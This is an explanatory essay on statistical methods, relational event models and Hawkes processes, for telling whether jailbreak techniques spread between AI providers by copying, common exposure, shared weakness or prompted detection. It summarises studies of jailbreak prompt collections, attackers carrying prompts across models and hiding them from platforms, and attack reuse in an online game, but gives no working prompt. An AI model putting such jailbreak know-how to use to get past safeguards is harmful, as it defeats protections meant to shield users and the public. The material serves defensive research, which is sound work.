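# Copying or common cause? Relational event models and the spread of jailbreak techniques across AI providers

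## Jailbreaks that appear at several AI providers, and what could explain the sequence

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to decline dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful requests or answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company post about the safeguards on one of its most capable models, says that probably no AI model can be made fully robust to jailbreaks. The post distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

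Some jailbreaks appear at one AI provider and later at others. The later cases may have been copied from the first, but a public post or a flaw common to all the models could also have produced the same order of dates.

A *provider* is a company that offers an AI model to users. A *jailbreak technique* is a repeatable way of making a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, rather than one particular prompt. The *first record* of a technique at a provider is the earliest dated report that someone used the technique there or showed that it worked there.

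Applying either of the last two terms requires judgement. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts (a prompt is the text that a user gives a model) from forums, chat servers, websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and sorted them into 131 groups by similarity of wording. A looser rule would have produced fewer, larger groups, and so more apparent cases of one technique at two providers. Many records also come from people whose job is to look for jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) drew its 28 jailbreaks from submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws), work by the British and American government AI safety institutes, and academic papers. A first record can therefore be the date a tester filed a report, and malicious use may have started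 earlier, started later or never happened.

### One sequence, four explanations

Suppose that a new technique is first recorded at provider A on 3 March, at provider B on 14 March and at provider C on 2 April. At least four different histories would produce this sequence.

One possible explanation is that people who got the technique to work at A went on to try it at B, and later at C. This is *contagion*, in which the technique's appearance at one provider causes its appearance at another. The term, borrowed from the study of disease, is slightly misleading here because nothing passes from A's model to B's. The technique reaches B only when an attacker submits it there, and the records of A and B may contain no trace of the person who connects them.

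Shen and colleagues found one such carrier on the chat platform Discord. The account, the most prolific they found, refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days in 2023. It quickly moved prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to newer models, including OpenAI's own GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Only the move to Bard crossed from one provider to another, so the account shows that such carrying happens, but a single account is little evidence of how common it is. Carriers can also delay sharing on purpose. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to the forum site Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking each other to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. That delay was between sharing platforms, not AI providers, but it suggests that a long gap between A and B is not good evidence that the two cases are unrelated.

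In a second possible history, somebody publishes the technique on 1 March, and people who use A, B and C read about it in the same week. This is *common exposure*, in which an event outside the providers raises the chance of the technique appearing at several of them. People can try it at B without knowing that it worked at A.

Public rankings of jailbreaks could be a common cause. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the up and down votes on JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreak prompts, to estimate when particular prompts went viral during 2023. It then simulated how users choose among them. A simulated novice picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to its net votes at that moment, so a prompt with 200 net votes is twice as likely to be picked as one with 100. This selection rule is an assumption, not an observation of real users. But if people behave at all like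 this, a prompt that climbs the ranking will reach attackers on every provider at about the same time.

The order in which a jailbreak appears at providers A, B and C may just reflect how many people were trying at each. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site where uploaders had to name the model they were targeting, Shen and colleagues found that about 90% of jailbreak prompts named GPT-3.5. Those figures date from 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals. But a provider that draws most of the attackers' attention will tend to have the first record whether the jailbreak spread by copying or had a common cause, so being first is weak evidence that it was the source.

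The line between contagion and common exposure is less clear than the definitions suggest, because it can depend on how whoever wrote the 1 March post found the technique. If the writer discovered it by experimenting on A's model in February, the success at A caused the later cases through the post, and the history is one of contagion. If the writer worked it out on a freely downloadable model and would have published it anyway, the post is an outside cause. The text of the post and all the dates could be identical either way.

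In the third history, *shared weakness*, the models have a flaw in common and different people find it independently, without a carrier or a post. Some flaws clearly do extend across companies. When Shen and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts written for ChatGPT on PaLM 2, a Google model, the most effective prompt succeeded in 91% of attempts. But exposure varies widely between providers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the same tests on four leading models. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

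Such results are hard to use to choose between histories, because the first two also require some overlap in weakness. An attacker cannot carry a technique from A to B unless it works at B, and a public post does no damage at a provider whose model resists the technique. The third history differs in that the discoveries are independent, which a test of whether a jailbreak transfers does not measure.

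In the fourth history, attackers have been using the technique at B since January without anyone there noticing. B's security staff hear of the trouble at A on 10 March, search their logs, and find the technique on 14 March. This is *prompted detection*, in which a provider finds a technique because it heard of it elsewhere. The news changes B's records but not the misuse itself, which may even have begun at B before it began anywhere else.

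News about one provider's model leads people to examine others. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among those tested, and both could. Anthropic was comparing capabilities, not looking for the jailbreak in competitors' models, so this is not a case of prompted detection, but a comparison like this could easily lead to one. Providers are also building channels for sharing such news. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and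 other partners. The better these channels work, the more sequences of first records they will create by themselves.

Real sequences may well mix these histories. B's case could come from a carrier and C's from a search of old logs.

### Why the explanation matters

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the general problem with a question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" If Ian and Joey both jump, Joey's example may have inspired Ian, which would be contagion. Or they may be friends because both love thrills. This is *prior similarity*, a likeness that existed before the events and leads people to act alike independently. Two models with a common flaw are similar in this sense. A third possibility is that both are standing on a bridge that is falling down.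 Shalizi and Thomas point out that the difference matters for intervention, because restraining Joey tends to keep Ian from jumping only if there is some form of contagion.

If provider A is in Joey's place and the technique spreads by contagion, then a fix at A on 4 March leaves fewer people who have seen it work and want to try it elsewhere, and a warning gives B ten days to prepare. A fast first response therefore protects everyone. A fix could also have the opposite effect for a while, if attackers locked out of A turn to B. Whether that happens is an empirical question. The obstacle to a fast response is at present partly organisational. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

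Under common exposure, a fix at A protects only A. The risk to B and C depends on whether the author warned the companies before publishing, how much notice they had, and whether the post contained a working text or only a general description. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities takes publicity into account through discoverability, one of its four components. A technique gets the full discoverability score if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has since proposed its own rating system. Neither scale can establish whether publication caused a particular sequence.

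If the models share a weakness and people keep finding it independently, neither a quick patch at A nor discreet publication will contain the jailbreak for long, because someone at C will find the flaw anyway. Companies would have to change whatever gave the models the flaw, most likely the methods they use to train the models and their safeguards, which is slower and more expensive than patching. If the sequence is instead the product of prompted detection, there may be no new outbreak to stop. Three first records in a month would then mean that security staff are reading each other's warnings, and a government that took the records for a spreading attack would be reacting to better detection.

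Providers can do harm by reacting too much or too little to a jailbreak elsewhere. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When provider B hears about A's trouble on 4 March, it has to decide whether to impose a similar burden on its own users before anyone has attacked it. The case for doing so is strong if attackers are moving from A to B, and weak if only A has the flaw. The consequences can also go beyond disrupted coding. After learning of that one report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June 2026.

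### The missing study

The relational event model looks suited to this problem. *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (Boschi and Wit, 2026) describes it as expressing the rate of an event between two parties as a function of past events and other external information. For jailbreaks, the two parties would be a technique and a provider. Researchers have applied such models to emails, bank transfers, patent citations, the movement of patients between hospitals and the dispersal of species. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that fits one to jailbreaks across AI providers.

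The closest work uses a different method and follows people instead of companies. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player guarded an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack made on their own account. For each attack a player received, the researchers selected up to five comparison texts that had been sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but had never reached that player. They then checked which texts the player used against others within a week.

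Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, against 0.03% of the comparison texts. Adjusting for the player, the moment, the text and its popularity left a gap of 8.8 percentage points. The comparison texts were circulating at the same time among similar players, so if general exposure had explained the copying, players should have used those texts too. Chen and colleagues also checked whether players were picking up other attacks from the person who had attacked them, perhaps through conversation, and found almost no sign of it.

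Players reused only 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them, so a defence that turns successes into failures should remove most of the reason to copy. But of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within the first day. If attackers on commercial models copy at a similar pace, a provider that takes a week to warn the others will usually be too late.

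That is a big assumption. The game allowed and rewarded attacks, and a player who had been attacked could go on to attack others. In the invented sequence, provider A is attacked but does not then attack B. The game's accounts ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Chen and colleagues compared texts sent to accounts with the same model and traced them from player to player. They did not study when a technique first succeeded against each company's model, or whether success against one made success against the next more likely.

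## How a relational event model describes the spread

Carter Butts, of the University of California, Irvine, introduced the relational event model in a 2008 article. A working-paper version, *A Relational Event Model for Social Action*, applies the model to radio calls among responders in the early hours of the World Trade Center disaster. Statisticians use event history models to estimate how soon something will happen to a person or a machine. Butts extended these models to events that connect two parties. In *A Relational Event Approach to Modeling Behavioral Dynamics*, Butts and Marcum (2017) describe the question behind the relational event model as "what drives what happens next".

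In the radio data, both parties were people. *Relational Event Modeling* (Bianchi, Filippi-Mazzola and colleagues, 2023) lists later studies in which the two sides differ in kind, such as editors and Wikipedia pages, or politicians and proposed laws. Techniques and providers also fit this pattern.

### The hazard of one technique at one provider

An event is the first record of a technique k at a provider j. The *history* at any moment is the list of all first records up to then. The *risk set* is the list of technique-provider pairs that could still produce the next event. With two techniques and four providers, the risk set starts with eight pairs, and each pair leaves it when its first record arrives.

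The model gives every pair a *hazard*, the rate at which an event that has not yet happened occurs at a given moment. A hazard of 0.01 per day means a chance of about 1 in 100 that the record appears within the next day. The formula has three parts:

hazard(k, j, t) = I(k, j, t) × λ₀(t) × exp[β₁x₁(k, j, t) + β₂x₂(k, j, t) + …]

The indicator I(k, j, t) is 1 while the pair is in the risk set and 0 otherwise. The researcher has to decide when a technique enters the risk set, and the decision affects the results. A technique cannot appear anywhere before someone devises it. If the researcher includes it from the start, its pairs will have no records for months while existing techniques accumulate them, and the model will find that records tend to go to techniques that already have some. *Reliability of relational event model estimates under sampling* (Lerner and Lomi, 2019), a study of edits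 to the English Wikipedia, counts users and articles only from their first edit. The same rule for jailbreaks would add a technique at its first record anywhere, so the model would explain how techniques spread but not where they begin.

The baseline λ₀(t) is the part of the rate that all pairs share. Butts held it constant, but later versions let it change over time. If attackers everywhere become busier in June, the baseline rises, and so does every pair's rate.

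The exponential part makes the hazard differ between pairs. Each x is a term, a number the researcher computes for a given pair at a given moment, and each β is a coefficient the researcher estimates from the data. Adding one unit to a term multiplies the hazard by exp(β), so a coefficient of 0.7 about doubles the hazard, −0.7 about halves it, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

Butts and Marcum also list the model's assumptions, including that the data contain every event and that no two events happen at exactly the same time. Jailbreak records can violate both. A provider may never publish a case, and researchers who test a new technique on three companies' models in one paper can produce a first record for each company with the same date.

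### Terms computed from earlier records

A term is *endogenous* if the researcher computes it from earlier events in the sequence. The endogenous term closest to the idea of contagion counts the providers that technique k has already reached, and gives recent cases more weight:

count(k, t) = sum, over every provider m with an earlier record of k, of 0.5^[(t − t(k, m)) / T]

Here t(k, m) is the date of k's first record at provider m, and T is the *half-life*, the time it takes for a past event's weight to halve. Lerner and Lomi weighted Wikipedia edits this way with a half-life of 30 days, so an edit counted as 1/2 after a month and 1/4 after two months.

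*Modelling Interaction Duration in Relational Event Models* (2026) attributes the fading influence of past events to people's forgetfulness. With jailbreaks, the influence more likely fades because providers patch the flaw and attackers move on to something newer. The right half-life is hard to determine. The players in Chen and colleagues' online game did most of their copying within a day, but one family of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

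In *Relational event models in network science*, Butts, Lomi and colleagues (2023) describe simulations by Arena, Mulder and Leenders in which an arbitrary choice of how influence fades could seriously bias the results. Lerner and Lomi, however, repeated some of their own analyses without any fading and found no meaningful change. A study of jailbreaks would have to try several half-lives, or estimate the half-life from the data, as Arena, Mulder and Leenders propose.

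Another endogenous term measures recent activity at provider j by adding up the first records of all other techniques there, with the same fading. The equivalent on Wikipedia is the number of recent edits to an article by anyone, and Lerner and Lomi found that the rate of further edits to an article rose with this number. At an AI provider, a positive coefficient on this term could mean that attackers are drawn to a target that others have already broken. It could equally mean that the company has just opened a bug bounty and testers are sending in reports.

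The count of providers already reached treats all of them alike. But a success at A is probably better evidence about a provider whose models resemble A's than about one whose models do not. The similarity-weighted version therefore multiplies each earlier case by a number s(j, m), between 0 and 1, for how alike providers j and m are:

similar count(k, j, t) = sum, over every provider m with an earlier record of k, of s(j, m) × 0.5^[(t − t(k, m)) / T]

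The researcher needs a measure of similarity that does not come from the spread of k, such as whether two companies build on the same openly available model. For first records of alien species, Boschi and Wit likewise describe terms that combine past events with outside data on trade and distance between regions.

Researchers can also infer similarity from the other techniques in the history. Lerner and Lomi include a term called the *four-cycle*. Applied to jailbreaks, it would raise the hazard of technique k at B if k and another technique, l, have both appeared at A and l has also appeared at B. The term's coefficient was positive on Wikipedia, and Lerner and Lomi suggest that users and articles cluster around shared topics. For jailbreaks, a positive coefficient would most naturally mean that A and B tend to fall to the same techniques, which is closer to shared weakness than to contagion.

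An *exogenous covariate* is a measured driver from outside the sequence. One example is a term that equals 1 for every pair involving provider j during the month after j releases a new model, and 0 otherwise. Another equals 1 for every pair involving technique k once somebody has posted k publicly. A new first record at B immediately changes the endogenous count for k, but it does not change the date of the release or the post. The model can include both kinds of term, so researchers can check whether earlier records still help to predict later ones after allowing for the post, but only if they know about the post.

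### A worked example

Suppose there are four providers, A to D, and two techniques, X and Y, both already usable on day 0. X is first recorded at A on day 0 and at B on day 5. Y is not recorded anywhere. The half-life is 10 days, and the model has a single term, the weighted count of providers already reached.

By day 10, the case at A is one half-life old and counts as 0.5. The case at B is half a half-life old and counts as 0.5^0.5, or 0.707. The count for X is 0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207, and the count for Y is 0. With a coefficient of 1, each remaining X pair has a weight of exp(1.207) = 3.34, and each Y pair has a weight of exp(0) = 1. Six pairs are left in the risk set, and their weights total 2 × 3.34 + 4 × 1 = 10.69. If the next event comes on day 10, the chance that it is X at C is 3.34 / 10.69 = 0.313.

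| Possible next event | Weighted count | Weight, coefficient 1 | Chance, coefficient 1 | Chance, coefficient 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at C | 1.207 | 3.34 | 0.313 | 0.167 |
| X at D | 1.207 | 3.34 | 0.313 | 0.167 |
| Y at A, B, C or D (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.167 |

With a coefficient of 0 the history makes no difference, and each of the six pairs has the same chance of 1/6.

These numbers depend on how the researcher builds the term. With a coefficient of 1, the chance of X at C falls to 0.191 if the half-life is 2 days and rises to 0.365 if it is 30 days. Lerner and Lomi replaced most of their counts with log(1 + count), because a few very large values would otherwise dominate. With the original half-life of 10 days, that change would lower the chance to 0.262.

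The similarity-weighted version gives C and D different chances of X. Suppose C has a similarity of 0.9 to B and 0.2 to A, while D has a similarity of 0.2 to both. The chance of X is then 0.284 at C and 0.173 at D.

In a real study the coefficient is unknown, so the researcher estimates it from the events. For each event, the researcher calculates the chance, under the model, that it would involve the pair it did, and multiplies these chances together. The product is the *partial likelihood*, and the best estimate of the coefficient is the value that makes it largest.

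In the example, the record at A on day 0 has a chance of 1/8 whatever the coefficient, because no event precedes it. The record at B on day 5 has a chance of 0.201 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.143 with a coefficient of 0. If the third event is X at C on day 10, the product of all three chances is 0.0079 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.0030 with a coefficient of 0, so 1 fits the data better. The fit keeps improving as the coefficient grows, so there is no finite best estimate. If the third event is instead Y at any of the providers, the best estimate is almost exactly 0.

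A single record can thus change the answer completely, and three events are far too few. Boschi and Wit cite a common rule of thumb that a model needs ten events per coefficient, so a model with four terms would need about 40 first records. Computing power is less of a problem, because fifty techniques and ten providers would make only 500 pairs. Lerner and Lomi had to work with samples of the Wikipedia data, which had about 37 trillion user-article pairs by the end.

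The baseline multiplies every pair's weight equally, so it cancels when the researcher divides one weight by the sum of all of them. Anything else that is the same for every pair at that moment also cancels, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the total number of attackers changed from month to month. However, the partial likelihood uses only which pair had each event and ignores the waiting times between events. The dates matter only for ordering the events and working out how much each one has faded. A *full likelihood* also uses the waiting times, but it requires assumptions about the baseline between events.

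The example also depends on Y being a real candidate. If nobody had devised Y by day 10, the only candidates would be X at C and X at D, each with a chance of 0.5 whatever the coefficient. The researcher could then learn nothing about the coefficient from a third record of X.

### Adding instead of multiplying: Hawkes processes

Hawkes processes are another way to model events that seem to set off further events. Alan Hawkes introduced them in 1971, and seismologists later adapted them to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the basic version, which Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review, the rate is a background rate plus a contribution from each past event:

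rate(t) = background + sum, over every past event i, of μ(t − tᵢ)

The function μ is usually largest just after an event and then fades. Past events add to the rate in a Hawkes process, whereas they multiply it in a relational event model. If the baseline in the example is 0.01 per day, the hazard of X at C on day 10 is 0.033, of which 0.023 is due to the earlier cases. If attackers become twice as active and the baseline doubles, the relational event model doubles the whole hazard to 0.067. A Hawkes process with the same starting values adds the same 0.023 to the doubled baseline, which gives 0.043. Multiplying seems more plausible if a larger crowd of attackers also means more people to copy a success, but this is a guess about how attackers behave.

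Laub and colleagues explain that, in the additive form, some events can be thought of as immigrants, which arrive from outside, and the others as offspring of earlier events. If each event has 0.5 direct offspring on average, each immigrant leads to an average of one further event, counting the offspring of offspring. For several streams of events, *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) interprets the corresponding parameter as the average number of additional events that an event in one stream triggers in another. With one stream per provider, that would be the average number of extra cases at B triggered by each case at A.

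A Hawkes process can give each event a probability of being an immigrant, which is the background rate divided by the total rate at that moment. For X at C, with the numbers above, this is 0.01 / 0.033, or about 30%. This is a good estimate of the probability that the case at C was independent only if the background rate is accurate. If a public post raises the rate at every provider for two weeks and the background rate leaves it out, the model will classify many of the resulting cases as offspring. Even for earthquakes, Laub and colleagues call it "a serious challenge" to estimate the background and the triggering at the same time, because nobody observes which events are immigrants and which are offspring. The basic process also allows any number of events in a stream, so a researcher would have to adapt it to first records, which occur only once for each pair.

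### What a positive coefficient establishes

A positive coefficient on the count of providers already reached means that the hazard rises with the number of earlier cases. With a coefficient of 1, the hazard is 2.7 times as high for each additional provider reached. This association alone does not show that one case caused another. Researchers do sometimes use the word "contagion". Butts and colleagues describe a study of gang conflict in Los Angeles by Gravel and others as explaining how one violent incident generates further violence, in a "contagion process". Retaliation is a well-known mechanism for this among gangs, but it does not operate among AI providers.

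The coefficient alone shows only that events follow related events sooner than the rest of the model predicts. If adding a term substantially improves the fit, Butts and Marcum conclude only that the mechanism it represents is "predictive" of the observed process.

The estimate for one effect can depend heavily on which other effects the model includes. Butts and Marcum analysed 481 radio calls among 37 named people in a police unit that responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. In one version of their model, the coefficient for calling back the person who had just called was 7.50, which multiplies the hazard by about 1,800. When they added terms for how recently each pair had been in contact and fitted the model to the same calls, the coefficient fell to 4.89, a factor of about 130. Part of the apparent response to the last call was a more general tendency to talk to recent contacts.

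A researcher can add a term only for something that someone has measured. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a scientific paper that other authors may cite because it already has many citations, or because it is good. X may likewise be a better technique than Y, easier to use and effective against more models. It would then collect first records faster than Y even if every attacker worked alone, and its count of earlier providers would be a rough measure of its quality. A very small p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the term had no effect) does not rule this out. Butts and colleagues warn that in large datasets such unmeasured differences often produce strikingly low p-values that the evidence does not justify.

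The model uses only the dates of the records, so either a public post about X on day 0 or prompted detection at B and C could produce the same positive coefficient.

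## What the mathematics allows the model to separate

In the worked example, X at C had a 0.313 chance of being the third record, because two earlier cases of X and a contagion coefficient of 1 gave each remaining X pair a weight of 3.34, against 1 for each Y pair. Now suppose there is no contagion, so the coefficient is 0, but somebody has published X, and by day 10 the post multiplies the hazard of X at every provider by 3.34. The weights are the same, so X at C again has a chance of 3.34 / 10.69 = 0.313.

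The rest of the sequence does not distinguish contagion from a common cause either. Under contagion, the single earlier case gave the X pairs a weight of 2.03 on day 5. A post whose effect grows from 2.03 on day 5 to 3.34 on day 10, as more people read it, gives all three events the same chances as contagion does, so the product is also 0.0079. A post that appears just after the first record and has a constant effect of 3.34 fits slightly better, with a product of 0.0093. A researcher who did not know about the post would see a good fit for contagion and no sign of a mistake.

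### Why more data would not be enough

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if different values of it always produce different patterns in the data. If two values produce the same pattern, collecting more of the same data cannot show which is right. Shalizi and Thomas proved that contagion is not identifiable when unobserved traits influence both people's connections and their behavior, unless the researcher makes strong further assumptions.

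In their argument, Joey jumped off the bridge yesterday, his friend Ian jumps today, and Joey had no influence on Ian. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey loves thrills. Because people tend to befriend others like themselves, it is also evidence that Ian loves thrills, which makes Ian more likely to jump. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's whether or not it had any effect on him. This remains true if the researcher adds each person's earlier behaviour or a third friend to the analysis, or assumes that all the relationships between the variables are linear. To remove this source of association, the researcher has to measure either the traits that affect the behaviour or the traits that affect the friendships.

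With jailbreaks, the quality of X alone can link a record at A to a later one at B, even if the two companies have nothing special in common.

Even if records at A often precede records at B and rarely follow them, A may not have influenced B. A could come first because it is easier to break or has more testers. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used direction as evidence of influence in a study of obesity among friends, where they expected people to be influenced more by the friends they named than by those who named them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who each named one friend and had no influence on one another. Over 5,000 runs, the estimated influence was stronger in the expected direction about 77% of the time, because a hidden trait affected both whom people named and how they behaved.

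Shalizi and Thomas also suggested the more modest goal of working out the strongest association that prior similarity could produce by itself. Any stronger association would then be evidence of contagion. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) takes up the idea of bounds.

The economist Charles Manski set out a related problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), and his work distinguishes three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. In an *endogenous effect*, a person's tendency to do something varies with how common the behaviour is in the group (Manski 2006). Contagion is one example. In a *contextual effect*, the tendency varies with the characteristics of the other members. For example, a free service at A might attract hobbyists who also try their prompts at B, so that B's hazard depends on what sort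 of company A is and not on whether anything has worked there. In a *correlated effect*, members behave alike because they face similar environments or are similar themselves. Common exposure and shared weakness are both correlated effects.

Endogenous and contextual effects are hard to separate even without correlated effects. Suppose that a person's behaviour y depends on the group's average behaviour ȳ and its average characteristics x̄:

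y = α + βȳ + γx̄ + individual variation

Averaging over a large group gives ȳ = (α + γx̄) / (1 − β). A group with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1 therefore has the same average behaviour as a group in which all three are 0.5, although only the second has an endogenous effect. Manski called this the *reflection problem*, because the average that supposedly influences the members is made up of their own behaviour.

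Dated records avoid part of this problem, because a case on 14 March cannot have caused one on 3 March, but they do not help with correlated effects.

### What the order of events adds

*Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (Starck, 2026) studies decisions that people make once and cannot undo, such as getting vaccinated. First records have the same form, because each pair can have only one. In Starck's model, every person has a rate of acting, and the peer effect is any change in that rate when a peer acts.

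Starck describes a group in which everyone is connected to everyone else and has the same baseline rate. Once one person acts, all the others are open to influence, so the rate without influence can no longer be observed. Starck concludes that a positive peer effect cannot be distinguished from a higher baseline rate in this case, even if the order in which people acted is known. The same problem arises for a single technique when the model uses the count of providers already reached, because using that count means assuming that a case at any provider has the same effect on all the others.

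The order becomes informative in a very large network where each person has only a few peers. A researcher who also knows of every common cause can then separate the different effects without assuming a particular mathematical form for them. Starck calls these data requirements strong, and a handful of AI companies would not meet them.

Jailbreak records look more like Starck's other case, many small groups with no connections between them. Each technique would be a group of perhaps five or ten providers, and every new technique would add another group. Peer effects are identifiable as long as nothing unmeasured raises or lowers the rates of a whole group. If something does, as a public post about X would, identification generally fails unless the researcher can add information or further assumptions.

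How much an unmeasured common cause distorts the results depends on its size. Starck simulated 1,000 people in groups whose rates differed by a factor of up to 2.7 for unmeasured reasons, and found that this only moderately distorted the test for peer effects. The distortion became severe when the analysis also lacked important information about the individuals. Both problems are likely with jailbreaks, and a widely read post could easily change rates by more than a factor of 2.7.

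### Three kinds of outside shock

An outside event can bias the contagion coefficient or leave it alone, depending on which technique-provider pairs it affects.

Suppose a school holiday doubles the number of attackers everywhere. The doubling cancels in the partial likelihood, as the shared baseline does, so the chance of X at C on day 10 is still 0.313 and the holiday does not bias the contagion coefficient. This holds only if the holiday changes the rate for every technique-provider pair by the same factor. If the extra attackers are novices who try only easy techniques, the holiday raises the rates of those techniques more than others, and its effect no longer cancels.

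A researcher may also want to know how much the holiday mattered, which cannot be estimated from the ordinary partial likelihood. Lembo, Juozaitienė and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Relational event models with global covariates*, where they estimated how temperature and rain affected about 350,000 rides on hired bicycles in Washington, D.C. The weather at any moment was the same for every pair of stations, which makes it a *global covariate*.

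They solve this by giving each pair a random delay and moving its whole history later by that amount. In the jailbreak example, suppose the number of attackers doubles on day 8, the pair X at C gets a delay of 2 days, and Y at D gets a delay of 7. The record of X at C moves from day 10 to day 12. On day 12 of the shifted timeline, Y at D is where it really was on day 5, before the increase, so at that point the doubling applies only to X at C. Between just these two pairs, the chance of X at C is 0.87 if attackers doubled and 0.77 if they did not, so the event carries some information about the increase.

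Lembo and colleagues compare each event with one randomly chosen pair that had no event at that moment, which keeps the computation manageable. If the delays are too short, both pairs will have had the same weather. In their simulations, very long delays left about 80% of events with no other pair for comparison. Most of these simulations used between 1,000 and 9,000 events, so a few dozen jailbreak records would probably give very imprecise estimates. The contagion coefficient, however, can be estimated without this step.

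The public post about X is a shock of the second kind, which raises the hazard of one technique at every provider, so it does not cancel when the researcher compares X with Y. After the post, records of X become more frequent and the count of providers reached by X rises with them. In the model, a high count therefore predicts more records. A free tool that automates X would have the same effect, as would a lasting difference in quality between X and Y, although that difference is not a shock in the usual sense.

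In the third kind, the shock affects one technique at only some providers. Somebody might post X in a forum whose members mostly use B and C, or publish a version that works only on B's and C's models. Prompted detection can also take this form, if the security teams at B and C exchange warnings without including D's. The records at B and C will then be close together in time for a reason unrelated to attackers moving between them.

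### Comparing providers within a technique

If a researcher knows about a post, the simplest solution is to add a covariate for it. *Stratifying by technique* is a way of dealing with posts that nobody has noticed. It replaces the common baseline λ₀(t) with a separate baseline λₖ(t) for each technique k, which can rise and fall in any way:

hazard(k, j, t) = I(k, j, t) × λₖ(t) × exp[β₁x₁(k, j, t) + β₂x₂(k, j, t) + …]

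Each term of the partial likelihood then involves only one technique. Given that the next record of X comes on day 10, the term is the probability that the record is at C rather than at another provider that had no record of X yet. Y is not part of this comparison. The baseline λₖ(t) multiplies the weight of X at C and at D equally, so it cancels, along with every influence that affects X equally at both, including the post, the free tool and the quality of X.

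Unfortunately, the simple measure of contagion disappears too. The count of providers already reached by X is 1.207 for C and also 1.207 for D, because it depends only on the technique and the date. For any coefficient β, the chance of C is

exp(1.207β) / [exp(1.207β) + exp(1.207β)] = 1/2

A baseline that can take any shape can reproduce any effect the count might have had, so the data contain no information about β and a better estimation method would not help.

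Only terms that differ between providers remain. One such term could be exposure through shared users, which has the same form as the similarity-weighted count but uses the overlap between two providers' users as the weight. Suppose the overlap is 0.9 between B and C and 0.2 between every other pair of providers. On day 10, C's exposure to X is 0.9 × 0.707 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.736, and D's is 0.2 × 0.707 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.241. The probability that the next record of X is at C is 0.621 if the coefficient on this exposure is 1, and 0.5 if it is 0. A post that multiplies the hazard by 3.34 at both providers changes neither probability.

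| Shock | Example | Effect when comparing all pairs | Effect when stratifying by technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques, all providers | More attackers everywhere | Cancels | Cancels |
| One technique, all providers | A widely read post about X | Can imitate contagion | Cancels |
| One technique, some providers | A post about X in a forum for users of B and C | Can imitate contagion | Can still imitate contagion |

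The stratified model addresses a narrower question than the original one, namely whether earlier cases raise the hazard *more* at providers that share users with those already affected. If attackers announced every success on a site that users of all the providers read, contagion could be very strong but equally strong at C and D, and the coefficient would then be about 0. A positive coefficient would be some evidence for contagion through shared users, but a coefficient of 0 would not rule out contagion by other routes.

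Stratifying also leaves few informative events. Suppose there are five providers and a technique eventually reaches all of them. At its first record there is no history, so exposure is 0 everywhere and each provider has a 1/5 chance of being the one recorded, whatever the coefficient. At its fifth record only one provider is left, so its chance is 1 regardless. Only the second, third and fourth records provide information about contagion, and a technique that stops after two providers contributes just one informative event. By the rule of thumb of ten events per coefficient that Boschi and Wit cite, a model with four coefficients would need at least 14 techniques that each reached four or five providers, or 40 that each reached two.

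Some of those coefficients will have to account for differences between the providers themselves, which do not cancel. The largest providers probably share many users, and they also attract the most attackers. Without a term for size, the model's estimate of contagion could therefore reflect their popularity instead. Differences in how hard each company looks for jailbreaks could distort the estimate in the same way.

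### Which similarity to use as a weight

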